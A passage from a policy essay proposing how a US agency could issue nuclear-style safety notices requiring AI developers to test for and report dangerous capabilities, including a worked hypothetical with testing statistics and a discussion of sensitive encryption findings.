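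Ortega's scheme covers only models that are public, but a developer may find a dangerous capability before release, as OpenAI did with Astra. A better trigger for a notice is a result on a test the agency has defined, whether or not the model is public. The agency has to define the test because companies' own levels are not comparable.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if companies must give the cause before they have found it. An AI developer could follow the nuclear pattern by reporting the test result by phone within 24 hours and explaining it in writing two weeks later.

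Requiring developers to report findings gives them a reason not to test. Congress would therefore have to require testing as well as reporting, and penalise companies that falsified either. It should also let employees, customers and outside testers report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

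### Who decides whether it matters elsewhere

Someone then has to judge whether other developers' models are likely to have the same capability. If the result depended on a tool that only one company has, a notice may be unnecessary. If ordinary tools were enough, or another company's model comes close on the same test, the agency should ask all developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff may therefore be able to make that comparison within a day or two.

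One named official should make the decision, to avoid the lack of coordination that weakened the NRC's programme before 2003. Each year, the agency should also recheck a sample of the findings it dismissed.

*Beyond Training* (2026) draws another lesson from aviation, where accident investigators are separate from both the airlines and the regulator. Without that separation, it argues, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. But investigators also need a way to make the regulator respond. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the EU's panel of scientists can raise concerns about a model but cannot compel access or action. For another part of the AI Act, it proposes that credible evidence should lead to a reasoned decision within a fixed period. An American law could let investigators recommend a notice and give the regulator two days to send it or explain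 in writing why not.

For this step, the law would have to give investigators access to unreleased models and protect the trade secrets they learn.

### What to send and how to get answers

Two types of notice would probably be enough, one that only informs developers and one that also requires them to reply. GAO described the NRC's practice in 1991 as issuing a bulletin when prompt action was necessary or when licensees might not act without one. An AI agency could require a reply whenever its next step would depend on the reply. It should also share any fix that has worked, as INPO does with good practices, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*.

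The agency should prepare the form in advance and get standing White House approval for its questions. The NRC took six months to issue its bulletin after the Byron event, and an AI developer might replace the model in question in that time. The agency should also publish the procedure, because companies can't prepare to follow rules they haven't seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the secrecy of the government's current framework has annoyed smaller developers.

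A named officer should provide each answer under oath. It should cover models that the company uses only internally and give the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. An AI agency would have no licence to rely on, so it would need a law that imposed this duty directly, with fines large enough to matter to companies of this size.

### A duty to test and a power to pause

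The law should separate a developer's duty to test and answer from any duty to pause, much as the NRC's rules make it easier for the agency to request information than to require a change.

A reasonable suspicion should be enough to require every recipient to test its model. Testing might take a few days of staff time and computing, and a company with a safe model loses little else. A company that has to pause can lose customers and its lead over rivals, so before ordering a pause the agency should have to show that the company's own model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are inadequate and that a narrower restriction would not work. If every notice required every developer to pause, officials would hesitate to send one, and a developer that found a problem would be under great pressure not to report it.

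There is a serious argument for stopping everyone at once, because if only the developer that reports a danger has to stop, its honesty helps its rivals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among earlier proposals "Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would tie developers' pauses to the results of evaluations. A short hold could provide some of the same protection. While they test, recipients of the notice could keep running their models but could not release a new one or expand access to an untested one. Each company's hold would end when it showed that its model was below the threshold.

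Companies' promises to halt development may take effect too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for halting development only after a model has passed the critical threshold, because the model might be dangerous before anyone detects that it has crossed the threshold. The policy also requires the company to specify its safeguards but not to prove that they are sufficient.

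To impose a pause, the agency would need the power to issue an order that takes effect immediately. The developer should get written reasons and a quick hearing in court.

### Checking answers and ending a restriction

The agency should repeat some of the tests itself or have an outside laboratory do so. At Davis-Besse in 2001, the NRC relied on the owner's account of its own inspections. A developer that wants to release a model likewise has a reason to test it half-heartedly, and could also lower the model's score by giving it poor tools. The law would therefore have to let the agency test recipients' models as well as read their answers to the notice.

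If a company fails to comply, the government-run system that Mitch and colleagues outline has several penalties short of suspension, including a corrective action plan, rising fines and a public announcement that the company has not complied.

Each order should state what will end it, as the seismic orders of 1979 did. It should also expire on a fixed date unless the agency gives new reasons for renewing it. Otherwise a developer could remain under a restriction because nobody had found time to review it.

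Even after the notice is closed, developers should have to run the test on each new model for as long as the capability remains a concern, much as the NRC still checks restarting plants for the open-phase flaw.

### An invented case

The companies, dates and results below are invented. The agency has set up a well-defended practice network, and a model crosses the threshold if it breaks in without help in at least five of ten attempts.

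| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March 2028 | Developer A's unreleased model breaks in seven times out of ten |
| 7 March | A telephones the agency |
| 9 March | The agency repeats the result with ordinary tools and decides that other models may have the same ability |
| 10 March | Eight other developers receive a confidential notice with a copy of the network and the scoring rules; the short hold begins |
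| 13 March | Each developer names the models it will test and the officer responsible |
| 17 March | Sworn results are due |
| 20 March | The agency restricts A's and B's models for 30 days and tells C and D to make 40 more attempts |
| 23 March | The agency restricts C's model for 30 days and lifts the hold on D's |
| 5 April | A passes the safeguard test, and its restriction ends |
| 12 April | B passes |
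| 22 April | C has not passed, so the agency renews its restriction with written reasons |
| 9 May | C passes |
| June | The agency publishes how many developers it asked and how many had crossed the threshold |

One of the eight recipients has no model powerful enough to test. Among the other seven recipients' models, B's breaks in on eight of ten attempts, C's on six and D's on four. The remaining four each succeed at most once.

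D's model scores below the threshold, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent has a 38 percent chance of succeeding four or fewer times in ten. In 40 more attempts, D's model succeeds 12 times. A model at the threshold would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time, so the agency can be fairly confident that D's model is below it. C's model succeeds 24 times and stays above the threshold.

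The test can also raise false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent has a 15 percent chance of scoring five or more out of ten. If five developers have models like that, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold by luck is 56 percent. This is another reason to separate testing from pausing, because a false alarm then leads to a few more days of testing instead of a shutdown.

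The restriction covers only the models' hacking abilities, which A, B and C may offer only to approved security teams. B can keep selling everything else its model does. The restriction ends once outside testers, using the public version of the model with its safeguards on, have failed 60 times in a row to break into the network. A model that still allowed a break-in on one attempt in 20 would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing. The result depends on the testers' skill, since a more skilled attacker might find a way around the safeguards.

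The agency gets sworn results 11 days after A's discovery. That is fast, but the NRC allowed only ten days for answers to its 1979 bulletin on the seismic error. Most of the delay in that case came before the bulletin, so the AI agency's early work with A's model matters at least as much as the deadline.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Unlike most of the electricity companies that founded INPO, AI developers compete for the same customers. A rival that receives a notice learns that someone has built a stronger model, and it can probably guess who because there are so few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Having so few recipients also helps officials, who can telephone each one and quickly notice if any has not answered. Competition strengthens the case for sending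 notices through a government agency, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

AI developers have no operating licence that an agency could suspend. A law can serve some of the same purposes, as the European Union's rules already do. Federal contracts are a weaker substitute, since a company could avoid their requirements by not selling to the government.

The pace of change is a stronger objection. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* argues that slow-moving industries are probably the wrong place to look for techniques, because new AI models arrive every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. It uses nuclear plants as its example of slow-changing technology. The objection applies to much of the NRC's work. The agency took more than ten years to close its open-phase bulletin, and an AI agency that took that long would be asking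 about models nobody used any more. But the objection is weaker against quick questions, which the NRC has also used. An AI notice should refer to a capability rather than a particular model, and should lapse after a year unless the agency renews it.

It is also harder to know whether similar abilities in AI models have the same cause. In 1979 engineers had used the same computer code for five reactors, whereas two developers may get similar abilities from different training. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. A developer whose model fails to break into the practice network may simply have tested it badly. These are good reasons not to pause a company because of a rival's result, but the case for asking it to test still holds. The NRC made operators inspect their pipes in 1975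 before it knew why pipes were cracking. An AI agency could also count how often rivals crossed the threshold after a notice. If they almost never did after ten or so notices, the agency would know that it was sending them too readily.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict than to test. A developer cannot take back a model once it is published, so an order to limit access would achieve little. Ortega leaves these models out of the proposal but suggests that whoever hosts one might have to report incidents. The law could require the test before publication. The agency could also download models already in circulation, including foreign ones, and run the test without anyone's permission. If one had crossed the threshold, the agency could still warn the people who defend computer networks.

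Foreign developers that keep their models private are harder to reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious incidents. Of its 105 entries on the subject, 78 recorded the absence of a rule. Only two of Britain's 44 AI provisions covered incident reporting. An American agency passing on a warning would therefore often find that its foreign counterpart had no matching procedure. Congress could make answering the notice a condition of selling to American customers, but that would reach only some foreign companies. A domestic pause would then be much harder to defend, because the paused company might fall behind a foreign rival that had never run the test.

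### Findings that are dangerous to describe

The encryption warnings of December 2026 are an example of official notices that left out the finding. In their joint statement of 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but they did not say which. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, named no algorithms in its own statement the next day.

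People guessed at what the advisories meant. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that both main kinds of encryption used on the web were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly to newer methods. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which could take down important systems.

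The secrecy was also incomplete. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the flagged methods what kind of attack the companies might have found. Whether or not he was right, a list of remedies can give clues about the problem.

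An AI agency could write three versions of a sensitive notice. The public would see only its title, date and number of recipients. Developers would receive the test. Only a few officials and the company that made the discovery would know the method.

A test is easiest to share without revealing the method when it measures hacking ability. In the hypothetical case, the other developers receive a practice network and scoring rules, so they can find out whether their models can break in without learning how developer A's model did it. A test for a weakness in encryption could also keep the method secret, because the agency could ask a model to recover an encrypted message and check the answer without knowing how the model got it.

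If the agency asked every developer to attack one particular cipher, they would all know where to look. To avoid this, it could include that cipher among several others, or have its own staff run the test and tell each company only the result. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as their methods, so they may think even the timing could help someone.

Restricted notices can also go without proper review, as some of the NRC's security advisories did after September 2001. An AI agency should have to publish each notice after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless it can justify keeping the text secret longer.

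### Should voluntary sharing ever lead to a report?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing should not trigger a duty to report. This warning should be taken seriously, because engineers need to compare problems they only half understand without consulting a lawyer first. The Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit most near misses better, since a broad reporting duty would bury the important cases, as happened at the NRC before Three Mile Island.

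Sharing information voluntarily should not always exempt a company from reporting it. Nuclear licensees must report serious events to the NRC whether or not they have told INPO. According to GAO, by 1991 the NRC also required its resident inspectors to read INPO's evaluations and make sure that utilities had reported every significant safety issue in them. The inspectors could not keep the evaluations or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

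The NRC's 2007 agreement with INPO made a similar distinction. Either party could withhold unverified or privileged information. But if a party verified the information and an important safety conclusion came to depend on it, that party was supposed to take timely steps to lift the restriction.

Companies kept giving INPO information under these rules, which is good evidence that sharing can survive alongside a strict reporting duty. This evidence is limited because outsiders don't know what plants left out, and because leaving INPO would have been much harder for a utility than leaving the Forum would be for an AI company. An AI law should therefore protect the sharing channel more than the nuclear rules did. *Beyond Training* endorses the aviation principle of separating reporting from liability, so that honest reporting does not increase a company's legal risk.

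A workable rule would require a developer that found its model had crossed the threshold to report that result, whether or not it had told the Forum or anyone else. Regulators could not use what it told the Forum as evidence against it. A developer that heard about a rival's finding would not have to report the rival. It might still avoid testing its own model for fear of what it would have to report, but the rival's report would normally lead to a notice requiring it to test.
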